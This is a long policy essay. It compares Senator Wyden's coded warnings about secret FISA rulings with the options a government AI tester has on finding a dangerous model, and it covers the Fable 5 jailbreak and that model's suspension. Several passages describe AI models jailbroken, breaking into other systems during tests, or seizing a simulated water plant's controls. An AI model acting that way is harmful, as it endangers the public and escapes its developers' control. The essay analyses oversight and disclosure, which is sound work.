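Wyden first raised the interpretation in a Senate speech on 10 March that his office published as *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance* (2026). Section 702 was due to expire the next month. He told senators that an example of secret law "directly affects the privacy rights of Americans" and that successive administrations had refused his requests to declassify it, although Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, had yet to reply. He distinguished it from another secret, how the government interprets a 2024 amendment that lets it compel anyone with "access" to communications to help with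 collection. Wyden thought the amendment's wording could cover someone who repairs cable boxes. The Biden administration had promised to use the amendment narrowly, but the terms of that promise are also classified.

Wyden predicted that when the older interpretation came out, Americans would "be stunned that it took so long" and that Congress had debated the law with so little information. Techdirt's headline turned this into a prediction that people would be stunned by what the NSA was doing. The article quoted him correctly further down but concluded that the interpretation almost certainly meant mass surveillance, which Wyden had not said. In 2011 he had predicted that people would be stunned by the interpretation itself, and a reader who remembered that speech could easily take the new warning to mean the same thing.

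Gabbard turned Wyden down. In his floor speech of 16 April, *FISA*, Wyden (2026) told senators about the refusal and said he had left a classified written explanation of the problem in a secure room at the Capitol. Three days earlier, he had announced a similar letter for members of the House. This improved on 2011, when the paper available to senators was written by the Justice Department. Members who went to the secure room could now read the critic's explanation as well as the government's. Voters still could not, and there is no public count of how many members went.

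Much more is known about the court opinion. It deals with filters, software that analysts use to narrow down messages they have already collected. An analyst might filter everything collected from a foreign target to show only the messages that one person sent or received. If that person is American, the FBI's rules for searching Americans' messages ought to apply. Those rules, which Congress put into law in 2024, require agents to record a reason for the search and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer.

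The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) reports that Justice Department staff learned in August 2024 that the FBI had a filter whose searches nobody counted, audited or approved. The department told the court that the FBI had switched it off in early 2025. According to press accounts of the new opinion, the FBI was using another filter in much the same way, and the NSA and CIA had similar tools. If this is right, the government's published totals are too low. The FBI reported 5,518 searches for Americans' messages in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, but those figures leave out searches made with the filters.

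The court nevertheless approved another year of collection. It ordered the agencies to rebuild the tools, and the Justice Department appealed parts of the ruling. This account comes from *Senators*, an October 2026 article on the site VPNLab that relays reporting by *WIRED* and the *New York Times*. The *Times* had published the outline on 9 April, based on the administration's unclassified talking points.

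Wyden first described the opinion in a letter to colleagues on 13 April, writing that the court had found major compliance problems "directly related to Americans' constitutional rights" (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026). On 30 April he told the Senate that the ruling "found serious violations" of those rights (Wyden, 2026). The second description is stronger, because a compliance problem can be a failure to follow a statute, and the press accounts mostly describe failures of that kind. The opinion may well support both descriptions, but only people with access to it can check.

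### Cotton's threat and the letter of 30 April

Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the intelligence committee, made a similar complaint on the Senate floor on 30 April. Section 702 was to expire that day, after an earlier deadline of 20 April. Cotton and other supporters of the law wanted to extend it for 45 days while negotiations continued. Wyden proposed a three-week extension in a bill that would also have required the government to declassify the March opinion.

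The Senate can pass a bill within minutes if no senator objects. A single objection forces its leaders to use slower procedures that can take days, and on 30 April they had only hours. Wyden withheld his consent to the longer extension and accused Cotton of avoiding the court's opinion.

The Intercept reported that Cotton replied by accusing Wyden of a "long-standing practice of distorting highly classified material in public" and saying that one day there would be consequences, perhaps while he was chairman. The Constitution rules out prosecution for a floor speech, so Cotton presumably meant a punishment by the Senate, such as taking away Wyden's committee seat. No punishment has become public since.

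An accusation that a warning is distorted is as hard to check as the warning itself. Cotton could not say what Wyden had got wrong without describing the opinion. He could have called for its release to prove his point, and he did so by the end of the day, but only after Wyden made it a condition of his consent.

Cotton and Mark Warner of Virginia, the committee's senior Democrat, signed a letter to the director of national intelligence and the acting attorney general. The government was already reviewing the opinion for release, as the law requires. The senators wrote that they expected the government to finish the review and publish the opinion within 15 days, in time to inform the Senate's debate. Wyden read the letter into the record and let the 45-day extension go through.

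*Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, overstated what he had won. Cotton and Warner had promised to ask for the opinion's release, but the officials who controlled it had promised nothing. The committee could itself have voted on disclosure under section 8 of its founding resolution, but nothing public suggests that anyone asked for such a vote.

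The fifteen days ran out on 15 May, and the opinion had not appeared. In a statement from his office, *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*, Wyden complained that the administration had ignored the committee's leaders.

### The law lapses and collection continues

On 3 June Wyden left another classified letter for senators, this one describing what the court had found. By then the debate had shifted to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had pursued mortgage fraud allegations against Democrats who criticized the president. Senate Democrats warned that the appointment could prevent an extension of Section 702 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump's choice of acting intel chief threatens fragile surveillance-powers deal*).

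On 5 June a vote to begin debate on Section 702 failed, and the law lapsed on 12 June. Trump soon nominated Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, as the permanent director, which removed part of the Democrats' objection. But Trump repeated that he would sign no surveillance bill until Congress passed the SAVE Act, which would require proof of citizenship to register to vote. Baratta (2026) concluded in *Reclaiming the Majority Is One Way to End Warrantless Surveillance* that Trump, more than the Democrats, was now holding up renewal.

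The surveillance did not stop. The FISA court approves the Section 702 program for up to a year at a time, and by law an approval already in force continues until it expires. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) adds that phone and internet companies must still obey the orders they have received, and that they keep their legal protection when they do. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027. After that, without a new law, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target.

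The March opinion that allows the program to continue also contains the court's objections. Because the public cannot read the opinion, critics cannot quote those objections, even though supporters can cite the court's approval.

Another deadline, on 13 September, passed without the opinion's release. Congress requires the government to review significant FISA court opinions and publish them within 180 days, with redactions if necessary. In July Todd Blanche, the attorney general, had answered "Yes" when asked in writing whether he would declassify the opinion by the deadline. Clayton had told senators before his confirmation that the government was working hard on it. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, noted that Clayton's office has the duty to publish.

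Wyden and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote to Clayton and Blanche in October. They accused the administration of breaking the law, asked it to explain the delay and name the officials responsible, and gave it until 6 November to reply. Wyden was in a stronger position than in 2011, when he had to persuade people that a hidden document was alarming. Now he could point to a public rule, a date and a written promise, and anyone could see that the government had missed the date. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, made the same accusation without needing access to secret information.

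On 24 November the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, sued to obtain the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act. EPIC said the intelligence director's office had not responded to its October request.

The opinion was still unpublished on 4 December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a digest by the site anoni.net. Intelligence officials had asked Congress in November to restore the law, warning that delay endangered lives at home and troops abroad. Some supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, a plan described in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). As of 18 November, House and Senate negotiators had not decided whether to include it.

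The November elections gave that plan a deadline. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, and the incoming members may be more willing to require a warrant before agencies search for Americans' messages. Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wanted to renew the law before the new members arrived. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Wyden opposed any renewal without major reforms and said he had never felt so close to achieving them.

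### What a listener can learn from a warning

Most people who hear a coded warning cannot enter a secure room to read the classified material behind it. They can only judge how much more likely it is that a serious secret exists, given who issued the warning.

The numbers in this example are made up and are not estimates for Wyden or anyone else. Suppose two overseers each look into 100 secret matters, of which 20 are grave. The careful one warns the public in 80 percent of the grave cases and 10 percent of the others. The more excitable one also warns in 80 percent of the grave cases, but in 40 percent of the others.

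| | Careful overseer | Excitable overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 20 grave matters | 16 | 16 |
| Warnings about the 80 other matters | 8 | 32 |
| All warnings | 24 | 48 |
| Chance that a warning concerns a grave matter | 16 in 24, about 67% | 16 in 48, about 33% |

Before any warning, the chance of a grave secret was 20 percent. A warning from the careful overseer raises it above 60 percent, while one from the excitable overseer leaves it below 50 percent. Both catch the same number of grave matters, so the difference comes entirely from how often they raise the alarm over minor ones. This made Cotton's charge of habitual distortion worth making, since listeners who believe it will give less weight to every later warning from Wyden.

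Wyden's restraint is a better reason to take his warnings seriously than the claim that he has never been wrong. The list of warnings that came true doesn't show how often he raises false alarms, because that also depends on how many ordinary secrets he has seen and kept quiet about. Outsiders don't know that number, but it must be large, because he has served longer than any other current member of the two intelligence committees and has issued few public warnings.

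A second warning helps if it is independent. In the example, if two careful overseers investigated separately and both warned, the chance would rise to about 94 percent. Overseers are seldom that independent. Wyden and Udall had read the same paper and worked together, so Udall's agreement added less. In June 2026 Senator Richard Durbin told colleagues that he had read the March ruling and that it would change how they saw FISA. He is a longtime critic of the program, so his is not a neutral second opinion, but he had read the ruling himself.

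Even a listener who reaches 67 percent may not know how to act on the warning. For a senator voting on whether to renew a law, 67 percent justifies voting no unless wrongly ending the law would be more than twice as bad as wrongly renewing it. At 33 percent, voting no makes sense only if wrongly ending the law would be less than half as bad. Supporters of Section 702 say that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, so they would consider ending it very harmful. A senator with only the warning to go on cannot weigh that against the harm of renewing the law, because the senator does not know how serious the secret problem is or whether an amendment would fix it.

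An ordinary citizen is worse off, because someone who believes Wyden about the older interpretation cannot tell whether it affects people who call relatives abroad, people who use a certain kind of service, or everyone. They can write to a senator asking for its release, but they don't know enough to decide whether to change how they use their phone. After the push notification letter, a worried user could turn off notifications for a sensitive app, and Apple knew what to add to its reports.

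### How much came from the warning and how much from leverage

The public learned a fair amount about the March opinion, but most of it came from reporters and the administration's talking points. Wyden contributed the exact date, his judgment that the problems were serious and, most importantly, persistent complaints that kept the document in the news after April. EPIC used his phrase "major compliance problems" in announcing its lawsuit. The public learned only that the older interpretation exists, that it affects Americans' privacy and that the government refused to release it. A careful reader could work out more than that about Section 215 in 2011.

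**Colleagues' votes.** Some senators joined the demand for the opinion's release. One said in a Senate speech, printed in the Congressional Record, that the American people deserved to see it before their representatives voted. But it is hard to find votes that the warnings changed. The June vote failed amid anger about Pulte, and the president's demand for the SAVE Act then blocked a deal. Himes and Warner still favored renewal in November, although they sat on the intelligence committees and the opinion was two months overdue. Warner had signed the letter asking for its release, so he evidently thought the public should see it but did not think renewal had to wait until then.

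The warnings may have done more to keep existing supporters of reform united. Wyden has a coalition in both parties, and a senator can support the demand to "release the opinion first" without deciding whether to require warrants. In October, the advocacy group Demand Progress and 22 others from the left and right urged congressional leaders not to renew the law while the administration withheld the ruling.

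**The agencies.** The pressure to change the filters came from the FISA court, which had power over the program and gave the government until 16 April to fix the problems or appeal. Demand Progress pointed out that this deadline applied whether or not Congress renewed the law. The Justice Department appealed. Wyden's speeches may have made appealing more awkward for officials, but there is no sign that they changed the decision. The speeches also did not get the opinion published, even though a statute, the committee's leaders and the attorney general's written answer supported him.

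Wyden's one clear success, the letter of 30 April, came from his power to hold up a bill on the day a law expired. He had been warning about the opinion for more than two weeks, and Cotton had not publicly asked for its early release. Within hours of Wyden's objection, Cotton signed the letter requesting it. Wyden also seems to attribute progress to this kind of leverage. In his letter of 13 April, he wrote that defenders of the law had refused serious talks about reform except when reformers could block a simple renewal.

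Wyden's leverage was limited. Because he could delay his colleagues, he won a concession from them, but it was only a request that the executive branch felt free to ignore. The continuing court approval also weakened his position. "Section 702 will not go dark," Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told CBS News. Reformers could more easily let the law lapse, because they could answer the charge that they were endangering the country, but the administration also lost little by waiting. The administration's position will weaken as March 2027 approaches.

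The two secrets allow a rough comparison between a warning alone and a warning backed by leverage. Wyden warned about both that spring, in similar words, and left classified explanations of both for his colleagues. He had little beyond the warning for the older interpretation, and he was refused. For the court opinion, he could also rely on a legal duty to publish it, press reports and a bill that needed his consent, and he got a letter from the committee's leaders and later a written promise from the attorney general. The comparison is imperfect, since the interpretation may be more sensitive and officials may have had better reasons to protect it. But it suggests that most of what Wyden won in 2026 came from the leverage, and that the warning mattered mainly because people learned from it what to demand.

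## What an AI tester who finds danger can do

Wyden's warnings were most effective when he could also hold up a bill. An AI tester has no comparable power, because neither CAISI nor AISI can stop a launch. The tester also lacks most of the senators' other advantages.

| Asset | Wyden and Udall | A government AI tester |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity for speech | Complete on the Senate floor | None, and a criminal statute protects company secrets |
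| Public platform | Speeches, open hearings, press attention | Usually none, since managers or ministers control publication |
| A vote to trade | One each, plus the power to delay a bill | None |
| Access | Hard to revoke during a term | Depends on a voluntary agreement |
| Record of accurate warnings | Public, and growing since 2011 | Hardly any, because most results stay unpublished |
| Time | Years, with known dates when laws expired | Often a few weeks before launch |
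| Outsiders who can check the claim | Almost none before the 2013 leak | Anyone with an account, once the model is on sale |

A tester's one real advantage over the senators is that outsiders can check a model once it is released. Nobody outside the government could examine the phone records program in 2011, but Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 within two days of its release in June 2026. The public therefore has to take a tester's warning on trust only until launch. After that, independent researchers can use even a vague warning to decide where to look.

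This helps less than it might, because outsiders test the public version, with its filters on, and by then criminals can use it too. Some models never go on sale because their developer uses them only for its own work, and Brundage and colleagues point out that these can also do harm. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, Anthropic confirmed that its own models had done the same three times.

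California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, gives the state some information about the models developers use internally. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from that use. The developers write these summaries themselves, and the public has no right to see them.

### Pressing the developer

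Suppose a government tester is examining an unreleased model with its safeguards on. In 7 of 20 attempts, the model takes over the chlorine controller in a simulated water treatment plant by exploiting a flaw in equipment that real plants use. The developer objects that the simulation had none of a real plant's alarms, and says it will release the model in 21 days.

The tester's easiest option is to argue with the developer, and experiments can settle much of the argument. The tester can add the alarms and run the test again, both on the new model and on the best models already on sale. If the new model still succeeds in 5 of 20 attempts and the older ones never do, the developer's objection has mostly failed. If an older model does just as well, the launch adds little danger and the tester should probably be less worried.

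Anthropic relied on a comparison of this kind to defend Fable 5. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company proposed scoring any method of bypassing safeguards, or "jailbreak", on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different attacks it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

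The water plant finding would score high on the first and perhaps low on the second, since it involves only one kind of equipment. The two sides might still disagree about whether to launch, but they would know which fact they disagreed about.

Only the developer hears any of this, so the tester risks almost nothing except time. The tester should therefore set a deadline for an answer, perhaps a week away, and ask the company to send the finding to its board as well as its safety staff.

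### Telling officials who can act

The tester can next tell their own managers, and then any agency that can act on the danger. Part of the problem is a flaw in the water plant's equipment, which the tester's agency can report without mentioning an AI model. It can tell the manufacturer and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises American utilities. In July 2026 the US government also launched Gold Eagle, a voluntary scheme that coordinates work on software flaws with AI companies. Fixing the flaw would protect the plants from this attack whoever tried it, though the model might well find another flaw.

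Stopping or delaying the model is harder, partly because it is unclear whose job it is. The June executive order divided responsibility for testing among several security agencies instead of giving CAISI the central role, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the government showed it could take a model off the market very quickly.

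### How the government suspended two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave selected partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government several times that Fable was coming, and that officials had not objected.

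*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on a call scheduled for another topic. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, which he did that day. Axios reported that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials.

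On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models. That evening a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred the company from giving access to any foreign national, even one inside the United States, without government approval. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut the models off for everyone.

The government did not publish or explain the order. Officials probably used an export control law under which the Commerce Department can privately "inform" a company that it needs a license, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chip technology to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal theory plausible for a model's weights, but doubted that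 using a model remotely counts as an export. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

Every account of the government's reasons includes Amazon's finding. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and had used export controls reluctantly when he refused. Other reported reasons rest on unnamed sources:

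- The NSA had been pressing for emergency controls before the launch. Anthropic had extended Mythos to about 50 organizations beyond a list the government had approved, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China.
- Officials suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, in a report relayed by Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it.
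- One official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

Some observers suspected that the administration was acting on a grudge. It was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's limits on military use of its models, and it took no similar action against other developers. Sacks denied any connection.

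Nothing public shows that a CAISI or AISI test prompted the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that both governments and private organizations helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) cites Anthropic's description of the model, which reported that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic launched the model anyway, and maintained that no tester had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

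The NSA apparently became involved after Amazon had raised the alarm. Officials asked it to review the findings, and it concluded that someone could remove or bypass some of Fable's protections, according to people quoted in The CyberWire's *Daily Podcast 6.16.26* (2026). So a government tester's adverse result did not keep the model off the market, but a phone call from the head of a large company did within a day or so. Few testers can get a treasury secretary's attention, as Jassy did.

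It is doubtful that the finding justified the response. Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tried could write the same attack code Fable had produced for Amazon. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. The government has published nothing that would let outsiders test its view against Anthropic's and Moussouris's.

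On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, in a letter reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The government lifted all the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that, according to DW, included looking for security risks proactively. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own AI testers had a higher opinion of the safeguards than the officials who pulled the models.

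This is somewhat encouraging for the tester in the water plant case, who has to convince only one official with the right powers. Lutnick, whose department employs CAISI's staff, did not need a public campaign, a vote in Congress or a published reason to act.

But a private warning can lead officials to overreact. The order cut off people who were using the models to defend their own systems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might also discourage developers from being open with the government. A developer that expects a tester's report to lead to a 90-minute ultimatum has good reason to share less. CNAS proposed a standing process in which CAISI and the NSA would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks, judge their severity and authorize safe public disclosure. Testers would then know where to send their findings, and developers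 would have some idea of what could happen next.

This route is less promising for a British tester. AISI can brief ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British utilities. But if the developer refused to wait, ministers would probably have to rely on persuasion.

### Publishing the danger without the name

If officials do nothing, the institute might publish the finding without naming the model's developer. Water companies could still disconnect the vulnerable controllers from the internet, and other developers could still check their own models for the same ability.

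AISI's colour-coded results of May 2024 are the obvious precedent, but the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) explained that they covered five models that were already publicly available. Even with five models, speculation about which versions AISI had tested began at once, Tech.eu reported. A report on a single unreleased model would hardly be anonymous if a major launch followed within three weeks. If two companies launched that month, people might blame the wrong one. The institute could wait and publish the result among several others, but then the utilities would get the warning after the launch.

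In the United States, the tester also has to consider the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905. Besides trade secrets, the Act protects information that "concerns or relates to" a company's processes, operations, style of work or apparatus.

The tester would argue that "7 of 20 attempts" is the government's own measurement and reveals nothing about how the company built the model. The developer would reply that an unreleased product's abilities are part of its confidential operations. Courts have mostly dealt with documents that companies gave to the government, so their decisions offer little guidance on a result the government produced by testing a company's product. The risk is lower if the agency publishes the result under a law that permits it, and much higher if one employee publishes it alone.

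### Revealing that a report exists

An even less revealing statement would be that the institute has completed a report on an unreleased model and is not publishing it. Journalists and legislators would hear this and could act on it. Wyden and Udall's 2011 amendment worked partly this way, because it identified a secret report by its date.

Anyone requesting records under the Freedom of Information Act must describe them well enough for the agency to find them, which is easier if someone has announced that they exist. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) could describe the White House's testing framework exactly, because an official had said it was finished. The Act gives an agency 20 working days to respond, but agencies often take longer. They may also withhold classified material and confidential business information.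 In the water plant case, the model could be on sale before the agency first replied.

The statement also carries some of the risk of full disclosure, because the existence of an unreleased model may be confidential and readers will assume the worst about a report they cannot see. But it would give the utilities no information they could use.

### Refusing to serve as reassurance

Developers often mention that governments have tested their models. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic cited its work with the US government and AISI as part of its case that Fable was safe enough to remain on sale. In a later account, it cited CAISI's good opinion of the safeguards. Both statements may be accurate, but the public heard them from the company, and an institute that disagreed would have had to contradict the company.

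In the invented case, the institute could tell the developer not to mention the test in its launch materials. If the developer mentioned it anyway, the institute could say publicly that its work did not support any conclusion that the model was safe. That statement would reveal no trade secrets or test results. Insurers, large customers and investors would be most likely to notice it, and they can put commercial pressure on a company.

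Deciding when to include the sentence is difficult. If the institute attaches it to every test, nobody will learn anything from it. If the institute includes it only when alarmed, the sentence becomes a coded warning, and the developer may claim that it breaks their agreement. A workable compromise would be for the institute to publish a rule in advance that a developer may cite a test only if it also publishes the institute's main conclusions. The developer could then either disclose those conclusions or not mention the test, and the institute would not have to single anyone out.

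The institute's leaders must make this decision, as with any official publication. An individual tester can ask for it and can refuse to put their name to a misleading summary. If managers insist, a British civil servant can complain to the Civil Service Commission, an independent body that hears claims that an official was told to breach the civil service's code of honesty and impartiality.

### Going to an inspector general or a legislature

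Once managers have refused, the tester is acting as an individual, and the law matters more. How well it protects the tester depends heavily on who receives the report.

| Who hears | A CAISI employee | An AISI employee |
|---|---|---|
| A superior | Protected | Protected |
| An official watchdog | An inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel: protected | A regulator on the government's list: protected if the matter seems to fall within its remit and the tester reasonably believes the claim is substantially true |
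| A legislator | Protected if the material is unclassified, and sometimes if it is classified | Protected if the matter falls within the remit of a body on the same list, and the other conditions are met |
| The press or public | Protected only if no statute specifically forbids the disclosure and the material is not classified | Protected only under stricter conditions, and never if making the disclosure is a crime |

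In the United States, 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8) forbids officials from punishing a federal employee for revealing what the employee reasonably believes is a violation of law, gross mismanagement, an abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Courts judge the danger by how likely the harm is, how soon it may come and how bad it would be. If the test was realistic, a finding that a model due to launch in three weeks can poison a town's water is strong evidence of danger by all three measures.

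Whistleblower law protects a report to the public only if no statute forbids the disclosure. The Supreme Court held in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) that an agency's own regulation does not count as such a statute. The Trade Secrets Act might count, since Congress passed it, so a tester who breaks it by giving the finding to a newspaper could lose whistleblower protection. This condition does not apply to reports to an inspector general, the Special Counsel or Congress, so a CAISI tester can give them even a company's trade secrets and remain protected from punishment at work.

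An employee may take classified material to Congress under this law only if the agency that classified it is outside the intelligence community and the material does not reveal intelligence sources or methods. Results that the NSA classifies under the June order would not qualify, because the NSA is part of the intelligence community. Section 2302 does not cover the NSA's own testers. A separate law, 50 U.S.C. 3234, protects them when they report to their superiors, an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but not when they speak to the public.

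A nondisclosure agreement cannot take these rights away. Under 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(13), officials may not enforce one against an employee unless it states that it does not override the employee's rights to report to Congress, an inspector general or the Special Counsel. They also may not use an agreement that forbids such reports. The rule binds the government but not the developer, so a tester should be reluctant to sign a separate agreement with the developer.

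Another statute, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), reduces the risk of prosecution. It protects people from liability under federal and state trade secret laws when they tell a government official or a lawyer about a trade secret in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This would help a tester who thought the developer had lied to regulators, but it might not help in the water plant case, because releasing a dangerous model may be legal.

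The tester also has to be careful about whom the complaint accuses. In *Aviles v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the whistleblower law did not protect a tax official who had reported a private company's alleged wrongdoing, because the government was not complicit. Other courts might treat a danger from a private product differently, but the tester would be safer complaining about the government's own conduct. For example, the complaint could say that the tester's agency knows of a danger to public health and has told nobody who could prevent it, rather than just that the company's model is dangerous.

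That is also the complaint an inspector general can best investigate. The Commerce Department's inspector general could find out whether managers suppressed the result, but could not order a company to delay its product. The Special Counsel can require an agency to investigate, but has 45 days to decide, and the agency then has 60 days to report. By then, the model would have been on sale for nearly three months.

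A member of Congress can act faster. A senator could call the company's chief executive that afternoon, demand a briefing, or read the result into the record at a hearing, as Gravel did. The Speech or Debate Clause would rule out a prosecution for that reading. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner made public something that General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, had told him about Mythos, according to TechSpot's account of a report in *The Economist*. In the version that spread, Mythos had broken into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours. *The Once and Future Fable 4* considered the underlying result a big deal but attributed that version to a series of misunderstandings, some inside the government.

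This came out on 11 June, the day Jassy called Bessent, but there is no evidence that it led to the order against Anthropic. It shows how the description of a test result can change when a legislator repeats it. The tester should give a legislator a short written statement that includes the number of attempts, the conditions and the developer's objection.

**The United Kingdom.** The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added Britain's whistleblowing rules to the Employment Rights Act 1996, which also covers most civil servants. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrong. One kind is danger to anyone's health or safety, whether an employer or an outside company is causing it, so on this point a British tester is better placed than an American one.

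Finding the right outsider is harder, because the government's list is built around existing regulators, such as those for workplace safety and data protection, and none of them obviously has the job of judging whether an AI model is too dangerous to release. Members of Parliament are also on the list, but only for matters that belong to one of the other bodies. A water regulator might be a reasonable choice here, because the danger is to drinking water. A parliamentary committee is another possibility, since privilege protects what witnesses tell it, but civil servants normally give evidence on behalf of their ministers.

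Section 43J voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer that would prevent a protected disclosure, so AISI cannot use an employment contract to gag its staff completely. But the section does not mention agreements that AISI or a tester makes with a developer. If a tester had signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer, a court would have to decide whether the public interest outweighed the promise.

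The protection does not apply if the disclosure is itself an offence, as it may be under the Official Secrets Act 1989. Section 4 of the Act makes it an offence for a civil servant to disclose without authority any information whose disclosure is likely to result in a crime. This can cover AISI results even though most of them are not about the intelligence services, defence or foreign relations, the subjects people associate with the Act. Publishing the prompts that make the model attack a water plant could easily be an offence under section 4, but saying that the model is dangerous probably would not be. The maximum sentence is two years, and the House of Lords held in *R v Shayler* (2002) that a defendant cannot argue that the disclosure served the public interest. The employment protections also do not cover staff of Britain's intelligence agencies, including any who work on an AISI test.

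Laws written for AI whistleblowers mostly do not cover government testers. SB 53 bars a developer from punishing employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It does not protect CAISI employees or evaluators from outside firms, because they do not work for the developer.

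The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go somewhat further by protecting contractors as well as employees who report AI dangers or security flaws. A freelance tester paid by the developer might gain protection, but a government tester would still depend on the older law. Neither measure would stop a developer from withholding its next model from the institute, which it can do without punishing any individual.

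These protections are also slower and weaker in practice than in law. A tester who has lost a job can seek reinstatement or compensation, but the dispute is usually long. The US board that hears such cases had too few members to decide any appeals from January 2017 to March 2022.

### Resigning with a general warning

A tester can resign and say publicly that they left because they could not support how the institute handled a danger. The press will usually pay more attention to this than to a serving official's complaint, because giving up a job suggests sincerity. The resignation may also encourage colleagues to come forward. But the tester can resign only once, and loses access to the evidence and any influence over the next test.

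Elizabeth Wilmshurst's resignation shows how much of an official's warning can fail to reach the public. She was deputy legal adviser at the British Foreign Office and resigned in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, because she believed the war was unlawful. The government released her letter two years later with a passage removed. Journalists obtained it, and it showed that the attorney general had changed his advice. Her resignation became important evidence in the argument about the war, but it did not affect the decision to invade.

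Leaving the job does not end most secrecy obligations. The Official Secrets Act applies to anyone who "is or has been" a civil servant. The Trade Secrets Act is less clear, because it punishes someone who discloses information while "being" a federal employee. Even if that wording exempts former testers, classification rules and promises made to a developer can still apply to them.

A tester who resigns can also expect people to question their motives. During the Fable dispute, Anthropic asked an outside security researcher to assess Amazon's concerns. The researcher had helped the Defense Department set up its program of rewards for finding software flaws. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the administration portrayed the researcher as a "radical Democrat". A tester with no public record would find such an attack harder to answer than Wyden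 would.

In the water plant case, a resignation on day 15 might lead a few reporters to ask the developer about safety before the launch. The tester could make this more likely by naming the subject: "Ask every company launching a model this month whether its model can attack water systems, and ask to see the tests." This statement reveals no test result and names no company, although a developer might still call it a breach. It also uses the tester's main advantage over Wyden and Udall, which is that outside researchers can test the model for this ability as soon as it goes on sale.

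### Disclosing the finding

The last option is to tell the public what the model can do. Everyone would then know, including the utilities, the developer's customers and people who would like to poison a water supply. The developer might delay the launch to avoid bad publicity. It might also go ahead, sue the tester and dispute the result, and most people could not judge who was right until the model was available.

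In the United States, a tester who discloses an unclassified result without authorization risks dismissal and prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act. A whistleblower defense against the dismissal might not succeed. If the government has classified the result, the tester loses that defense and may face prosecution under the Espionage Act, which carries up to ten years in prison for each offense.

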